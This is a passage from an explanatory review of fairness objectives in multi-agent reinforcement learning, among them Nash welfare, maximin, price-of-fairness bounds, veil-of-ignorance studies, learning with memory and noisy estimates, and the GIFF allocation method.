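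Recording one user's savings in cents instead of dollars leaves all the ratios unchanged, so the ratio axiom rules out any objective that responds to the change. This is reasonable if nobody knows how the users' units compare. But if the units are comparable, the axiom discards useful information. Suppose one traffic plan saves two commuters 1 and 200 minutes a week, and another saves them 2 and 100. Nash welfare scores the plans equally, so one extra minute for the first commuter makes up for 100 minutes lost by the second.

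Maximizing Nash welfare can also leave the worst-off person with much less than maximin would. Mandal and Gan prove that with n people, each gets at least 1/n of what they would get under the maximin policy, and that no stronger guarantee is possible. Suppose one action gives ten people 0.01 each, while another gives nine of them 1 each and the tenth almost nothing. The maximin policy always takes the first action, but the Nash welfare policy takes the second about 90% of the time, which leaves the tenth person with about 0.001 instead of 0.01.

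### Rewards inferred from behaviour

Designers sometimes try to infer rewards from people's behaviour, but behaviour doesn't reveal a common unit across people. If all of someone's rewards were a hundred times larger, the same actions would still be best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that even knowing every optimal action identifies the reward function only up to transformations that keep the same policies optimal.

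*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) rejects the sum for this reason. It also rejects Nash welfare and generalized Gini objectives, because inferred rewards have no natural zero either. A designer could rescale each person's returns to run from 0 to 1, as in Peitler and Schlag's rule, but this assumes that everyone has the same amount at stake. If F and G were the only options, their rescaled totals would be equal, even though moving from F to G would cost user 1 $6 and gain user 2 only $1.

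Alamdari and colleagues instead adapt voting rules that use only each person's own ranking of policies. One is the Borda count, in which an option earns more points from a voter the higher that voter ranks it. Since there are infinitely many policies to rank, they calculate the share of all possible policies that each person likes less than a given policy. The policy's score is the sum of these shares, so it still adds across people, but it adds ranks instead of returns.

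The Borda count violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 15 voters rank four options, and option z beats option x by 52 points to 51. One voter who prefers x to z then moves x above a third option and z below a fourth. Now x wins by 52 to 51, although no voter has changed which of x and z they prefer.

### What people choose for an AI that serves a group

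Another approach is to ask people which principle they want an AI system to follow before they know which position in the group they will have. Harsanyi and Rawls used this "veil of ignorance" in thought experiments, which led Harsanyi to the sum and Rawls to maximin. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) explains that they also made different assumptions about what can be compared between people. Harsanyi assumed that gains in utility can be compared, and added up the utilities. Rawls compared only levels, and applied maximin to "primary goods", such as income and rights, not to everything that affects a person's life.

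*Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) reports five online studies with 2,508 participants in the UK. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees, and earned a bonus for each tree in their own harvest. Some fields had many more trees than others. The participant chose whether an AI assistant would help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping players who already had good fields. Some participants knew their own field when they chose, and others chose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing it. The last column gives the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged behind the veil, divided by the odds among participants who knew their field.

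| Study | Set-up | Participants | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Written description of the task | 239 | 9.3 |
| 2 | Larger repeat of study 1 | 890 | 2.6 |
| 3 | Playable game | 891 | 2.2 |
| 4 | Participants knew that the other players were bots | 253 | 4.5 |
| 5 | Neutral labels, "Principle A" and "Principle B" | 235 | No significant effect |

Most people behind the veil chose to help the disadvantaged, and many stood by this choice later. After the harvest, the researchers gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. In study 2, some participants had chosen to help the disadvantaged but would now earn more under the other principle. Among these, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their field.

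Caution about ending up with a poor field could explain the choice, but attitudes to risk accounted for only 6.5% of the variation in study 1. Whether participants mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51.2%. Participants gave these explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying a decision they had made for other reasons.

In Study 4, participants knew the other players were bots, so nobody else could benefit from a fair division. The veil still made people more likely to help the disadvantaged positions, and mentions of fairness still predicted their choices better than attitudes to risk did. People may apply ideas of fairness out of habit, even to a group in which only one member has anything to gain. Their choices are therefore weak evidence that equality between artificial agents matters in itself.

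In study 5, participants saw charts of the same outcomes but no description of the principles, and the veil no longer had a significant effect on their choices. This suggests that wording matters.

Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that offering only two principles is a further limitation. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer, in which 34 groups of five students could also choose to maximise average income subject to a guaranteed minimum or a limit on inequality. Weidinger and colleagues report that Frohlich's experiments found support for combining a minimum with maximisation. With a guaranteed minimum of 3, this rule would select policy C (12, 4, 3) in the first comparison, whereas the sum selects A and maximin selects B.

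*Intuitions of Compromise* (Moore, Choi and Levine, 2024) compared more objectives, without a veil. It asked US adults to pick the best compromise among three health proposals that affected three equal groups. In one case, one proposal would cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others, while another would cut it by $51 for everyone. The first proposal has the larger total savings, but the second has the higher Nash welfare.

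When Nash welfare and the sum led to different choices, 54% of responses matched Nash welfare and 17% matched the sum if participants saw only the numbers. With charts, between 67% and 76% matched Nash welfare. Participants also preferred its choices to those of maximin and of a sum with a penalty for inequality. But Moore and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people preferred the highest total to maximin, so support for helping the worst-off seems to depend on the alternatives.

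Nash welfare also depends on where zero is set. Moore and colleagues measured each proposal by the improvement it would bring. If every group already had $100 in savings and the researchers had counted it, the returns in the example would have been (101, 201, 201) and (151, 151, 151). Nash welfare would then have favoured the first proposal, as the sum does. The participants may simply have liked equal improvements, which Nash welfare favours only for some choices of zero.

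Philosophers have objected to the veil itself. A chapter in Oklahoma State University's *Unit 5*, a textbook unit on justice, agrees with critics that the veil can lead people to ignore too much of the real world, but defends it as a way to reduce bias from personal concerns. *What is the general Welfare?* questions whether people with very different lives could ever agree behind it, because they can never have the same information. Weidinger and colleagues accept that evidence about people's choices can inform a decision about values but can't settle it.

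Both experiments also measured people's benefits in common units. Each tree added to a participant's own bonus, and each health proposal measured every group's benefit in the same unit, such as dollars or days. The results therefore give little help to a designer whose users want different things and have no common measure of how strongly they want them.

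## What non-additive objectives cost

The best policy under a non-additive objective can at most match the highest total reward across agents. Without a sum, the agents' rewards also no longer combine simply into one reward signal, which makes planning harder and learning slower. These drawbacks vary greatly in size. A fair objective may give up almost none of the total reward or, in the worst cases, most of it.

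### The price of fairness

Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, measure the lost total as a share of the highest total available:

price of fairness = (highest total − total under the fair objective) / highest total

*The Price of Fairness* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2011) bounds the share of the maximum total return that is lost when a central planner divides resources fairly among n agents, none of whom can have a negative return. The loss is at most 1 − (2√n − 1)/n under Nash welfare and 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² under maximin. Both bounds require every agent to have the same highest achievable return. They also require the achievable returns to form a convex set, as expected returns do when the planner can randomize between joint policies. Cao, Ding and Granot (2023), in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, later found the exact worst case for Nash welfare,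 which is slightly below the earlier bound unless n is a square number.

| Number of agents | Nash welfare, 2011 limit | Nash welfare, exact worst case | Maximin, exact worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 6.7% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 30.6% | 30.0% | 44.4% |
| 10 | 46.8% | 46.7% | 66.9% |
| 100 | 81.0% | 81.0% | 96.1% |

Bertsimas and colleagues show that an ordinary communication network can reach the limit on efficiency loss under maximin. Suppose three links in a row each carry one unit of data. Three local users each need a different link, and two long-distance users each need all three. Every unit that goes to a long-distance user therefore takes a unit from each local user.

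| Group objective | Each local user | Each long-distance user | Total | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0% |
| Alpha-fairness, c = 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.09 | 2.64 | 12% |
| Nash welfare | 0.60 | 0.20 | 2.20 | 27% |
| Maximin | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 44% |

The percentages for ten or a hundred agents are worst cases, and on many tasks the loss is much smaller. In the earlier repeated game, when two agents took turns exploiting each other, the outcome was more equal and the total was the same as in the unequal outcome.

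The percentage loss in the total can also exceed these limits if the conditions fail. In the example of two jobs that earn 8 and 2 on one machine, Nash welfare lowers the total from 8 to 5, a loss of 37.5%, because the jobs' highest returns differ. Cao and colleagues show that this loss is largest when one agent can achieve far more than all the others. Suppose a machine earns 100 from a full day's work for one agent and 1 from a full day's work for any of nine others. Nash welfare gives each agent a tenth of the day, and the total falls from 100 to 10.9. Whether that is a real loss depends on the units. If the numbers express only each agent's own preferences, the planner can rescale them to have equal maximums, but Cao and colleagues point out that years of life, minutes of delay and sums of money have a meaning of their own.

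If the planner can't mix options, Nash welfare and maximin can lose almost all of the total return, even with only two agents. Bertsimas and colleagues describe a planner who can either give everything to one agent, for returns of 1 and 0, or split the resources, which leaves each agent with a tiny return. If that return is 0.01, both objectives choose the split and lose 98% of the total. A coin toss for the whole prize would give each agent an expected return of 0.5 without reducing the total, but this helps only a designer who judges fairness by expected returns.

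The highest total may also be unavailable in practice. Flight delays cost US airlines about $10 billion in the year to September 2008. Researchers had already worked out schedules that would lower the total cost of delay, but most went unused. Bertsimas and colleagues think this is because some airlines would have done worse than under existing practice. A planner who needs the airlines' consent should compare a fair schedule only with others they would accept, and the fair schedule may have the lowest total cost among those.

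### Planning with a memory

The standard way to plan is to work backwards. The planner finds the best final action in each state, then chooses each earlier action to maximize its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to. This rule is called the Bellman equation. Ju and colleagues point out that it relies on the objective being the total of a single reward. Under most other objectives, a state has no single value, because the best action also depends on past returns.

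*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* shows how much expected Nash welfare can fall when a controller has no memory of past rewards. In its example, one of n users, chosen at random, receives a reward of 1. The controller must then give 1 to every user except one. If it remembers who received the first reward, it leaves that user out, and everyone finishes with 1. If it sees only the current state, which looks the same whoever received the first reward, it leaves out the right user with probability 1/n. Otherwise, the user it leaves out finishes with 0, which makes Nash welfare 0. Expected Nash welfare is therefore 1 with memory and 1/n without it.

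The number of possible states of a full memory grows exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent's running total can be any whole number from 0 to 100, two agents have about 10,000 possible combinations of totals and ten agents have about 10²⁰. In principle, the controller may need a different action for each combination.

Even when the controller has a memory, the best policy can be very hard to compute. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* proves this for expected Nash welfare by starting from a known hard problem, the division of indivisible goods. Items appear one at a time, and the controller gives each one to a person, whose reward is the value they place on it. A policy that came close to the highest Nash welfare would also divide the goods almost ideally, and finding a division within some fixed factor of the best is NP-hard. The example involves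 no chance, so the difficulty doesn't come from an unpredictable environment. It does depend on calculating welfare from the returns people actually receive. If the designer uses expected returns instead, the controller can allocate each item by lottery, and standard convex optimisation finds the best odds.

The problem is easier with few agents. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2023) extends the Bellman equation to track time and accumulated rewards. For smooth objectives and a fixed number of agents, this method finds a nearly optimal policy in time that grows polynomially with the size of the numbers involved.

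*Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* offers a method that needs less computation but lacks that guarantee. Ordinary Q-learning keeps a table that estimates the future reward for each action in each state. Welfare Q-learning keeps a separate estimate for each of the n users, which makes the table n times larger. To choose an action, it adds each user's estimate to the reward that user has already received and picks the action with the highest Nash welfare. The estimates are guaranteed to converge, but the resulting policy may not be optimal.

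The researchers tested Welfare Q-learning on a simulated taxi that could carry one passenger at a time on several routes. It achieved higher Nash welfare than any fixed set of weights they tried, because each set left at least one route unserved. It also did better than a policy that used the same table without remembering past rewards. Its total reward was the second highest, behind that of the fixed weights, so fairness reduced the total reward here too. Learning slowed as the number of routes grew.

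Some designers shrink the memory by discounting past rewards. *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes this so that the memory's size no longer depends on how long the system runs. If an agent can earn at most 1 per step and each step reduces the weight of older rewards by 10%, its remembered total cannot exceed 10. But discounting also erases old disadvantages. After 22 steps, a reward has about a tenth of its original weight. If each step is a day, an agent that did badly in the first month of a year would get almost no compensation in the last.

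*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) adds that fairness often matters during a process as well as at its end. A household that receives all its food aid in December may have gone hungry in June, even though its annual total equals that of other households. If a designer wants returns to be fair every month, the policy also has to keep track of the date. The paper's algorithm reduces the extra training this requires by generating additional training data automatically.

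### Learning from noisy estimates

Training on the sum requires only the agents' rewards, but training on Nash welfare also requires estimates of their expected returns, which change as the agents learn. The same action in the same situation can therefore receive a different signal later in training, and what the agents learned earlier goes out of date.

Errors in the estimated returns don't cancel out. Suppose an agent's true expected return is 4, and a small batch of episodes gives an estimate of either 2 or 6 with equal probability. The estimate is right on average. But Nash welfare weights the agent by one divided by its return, so the correct weight is 1/4, while the average estimated weight is 1/3, the mean of 1/2 and 1/6. The agent gets a third too much weight. With four times as many episodes, the estimate might be 3 or 5, and the average weight would be 0.267, still 7% too high.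 The excess is greater for agents whose returns vary more, so variance alone can raise an agent's priority.

In *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Ganesh and Aggarwal (2026) calculate how much extra data this bias requires. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs about 1/ε² samples to come within ε of the best score, while earlier methods of the same type for curved objectives needed about 1/ε⁴. Reducing the error tenfold would take 10,000 times as much data with those methods, compared with 100 times for ordinary reinforcement learning.

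Ganesh and Aggarwal prove that a designer can avoid this penalty. If the objective is smooth enough, the largest part of the bias cancels, and a standard training method achieves the faster rate. Alpha-fairness is smooth enough as long as every expected return stays above some fixed positive number. For less smooth objectives, they vary the batch size at random, so that most batches are small but an occasional one is very large. The algorithm corrects the small-batch estimates using the difference between the weights estimated from a whole batch and those estimated from half of it. The average result is as accurate as if every batch had been large.

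Their assumptions still exclude maximin and rank-based weights, because an agent's weight jumps when its rank changes. If two agents have expected returns of 5.0 and 5.1, a few lucky episodes can make the first look better off than the second, and maximin would then put all the weight on the wrong agent.

Two other groups of researchers give guarantees in terms of regret, which is the gap between the best policy's score and the score of the policy in use, added up over all training episodes. In the table, n is the number of agents, H the number of steps per episode, S the number of states, A the number of actions and T the number of episodes. The formulas leave out constant and logarithmic factors.

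| Objective | Source | Regret is at most about |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin and generalized Gini | Mandal and Gan | H² S √(AT) |
| Nash welfare, as a product | Mandal and Gan | n Hⁿ⁺¹ S √(AT) |
| Alpha-fairness, including the sum of logarithms | Ju and colleagues | C n² H² S √(AT) |

All three formulas grow with the square root of T, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, so the average gap per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples.

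The regret bound for the product grows exponentially with the number of agents, and Mandal and Gan prove that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth. However, much of this growth comes from the scale of the score. If each return can be as high as H, the product can be as high as Hⁿ, and dividing the regret by that maximum leaves n H S √(AT), which isn't exponential. The sum of logarithms has the same best policy as the product, but its regret bound doesn't grow exponentially. Ju and colleagues warn that the two bounds aren't directly comparable. Their bound also includes a constant C that depends on the objective, and it requires every return to stay above a positive minimum, because the slope of a logarithm grows without limit near zero.

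These results assume a single controller, so A is the number of combinations of the agents' actions. Seven agents with nine actions each have almost 4.8 million combinations. This number is so large because many agents are controlled centrally, and using an additive objective doesn't reduce it.

### An agent that can hardly improve

Objectives close to maximin can let one agent absorb everyone's effort. Suppose a robot with a faulty motor makes 1 delivery a day, and two other robots make 10 each. If the other two spend time helping it, they can raise its deliveries to 1.1 a day. The next table shows how far the helpers' own deliveries could fall before each objective would stop favouring the help.

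| Group objective | Lowest acceptable deliveries for each helper |
|---|---|
| Sum | 9.95 |
| Rank weights 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 9.90 |
| Nash welfare | 9.53 |
| Alpha-fairness, c = 2 | 6.88 |
| Maximin | Just above 1 |

Maximin would let each helper give up almost nine deliveries, and so would leximin.

If the first robot can't improve at all, maximin gives the healthy robots no reason to make more than one delivery each. Leximin and small positive weights on the other agents both correct this. *DECAF* (2025), which trains agents to allocate resources fairly, describes maximin as hard to learn because it changes only when the worst-off agent improves. Learning is harder still with two faulty robots. If both make one delivery, raising one of them to two leaves the minimum at one, so the successful action earns no reward. *DECAF* gives agents that rise from the minimum a larger share of any improvement,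 but there is nothing to share until the minimum rises.

A designer can also measure each agent against what it could achieve. Bertsimas and colleagues define maximin this way when agents' highest returns differ, dividing each agent's return by its own maximum. A robot that makes 1 delivery out of a possible 1.1 then scores 91%. If the other robots make 10 out of a possible 20, they score 50% and get priority. This is sensible for robots but harder to defend for people, because a patient who could gain at most one year of life would count as almost fully served after gaining eleven months.

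### Adjusting decisions without retraining

Some systems can avoid most of the training burden. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* presents GIFF, a method that leaves trained agents unchanged. Each agent reports its estimated return for each action, and GIFF adjusts these estimates. A central arbitrator then chooses the combination of actions with the highest adjusted total that the available resources allow.

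Suppose two agents have received 10 and 2 so far, and either would gain 1 from a job. If fairness is measured by a sum of logarithms, giving the job to the first agent raises the fairness score by log(11/10) = 0.10, while giving it to the second raises it by log(3/2) = 0.41. GIFF mixes these fairness gains into the agents' reports. It also compares each agent's fairness gain with the average gain if another agent took the job, which lowers the first agent's report and raises the second's.

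That comparison matters when an agent must give something up before another can have it. In one test, four agents shared a single job for 100 steps, and each handover wasted a step. One agent could earn 100 by keeping the job throughout, while constant turn-taking gave a total of only 50. The best fair plan used a few long shifts, which gave each agent 24 and a total of 96, only 4% below the maximum. Any gain to the job's holder raises the sum of logarithms, so without the comparison the holder would have kept the job. With it, GIFF came close to the best fair plan. The researchers tuned the strengths of the two adjustments by trial, and they didn't have to retrain the agents or tell them how long the task would last.

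They also simulated 1,000 vehicles serving real ride requests from a morning in Manhattan. GIFF reduced differences in the number of trips per driver while losing fewer passengers than an earlier method designed for ridesharing. When the weight on fairness was high, one version of the earlier method distributed trips less equally among drivers than no adjustment did.

Another test used data on households at risk of homelessness. The arbitrator assigned each household to one of four kinds of help, using estimates of how likely the household was to become homeless again. The researchers grouped the households by each of 38 features, such as race or family size, and compared the groups' average risks. For 90% of the features, GIFF could reduce the Gini coefficient by 60%. The researchers also tracked how much the overall risk rose, which helps because levelling down can lower the coefficient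 too.

GIFF evaluates each agent's gain separately and adds the results, which avoids searching every combination of actions. The sum is exact for alpha-fairness because that objective is separable. For rank weights and maximin, the researchers prove that the sum never overstates the true improvement from a single round of decisions, provided that the agents' estimates are accurate and no agent loses from what it receives.

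Accurate estimates are hard to get if the adjusted decisions lead to situations that the agents rarely met in training. GIFF also needs agents that have already learned useful behaviour. In Cleanup, selfish agents never discover that cleaning the river leads to apples, so an arbitrator using their estimates would have no reason to send anyone there. A designer would first have to train the agents to cooperate, for example by rewarding them for the group's total reward, before adjusting who cleans and who harvests.
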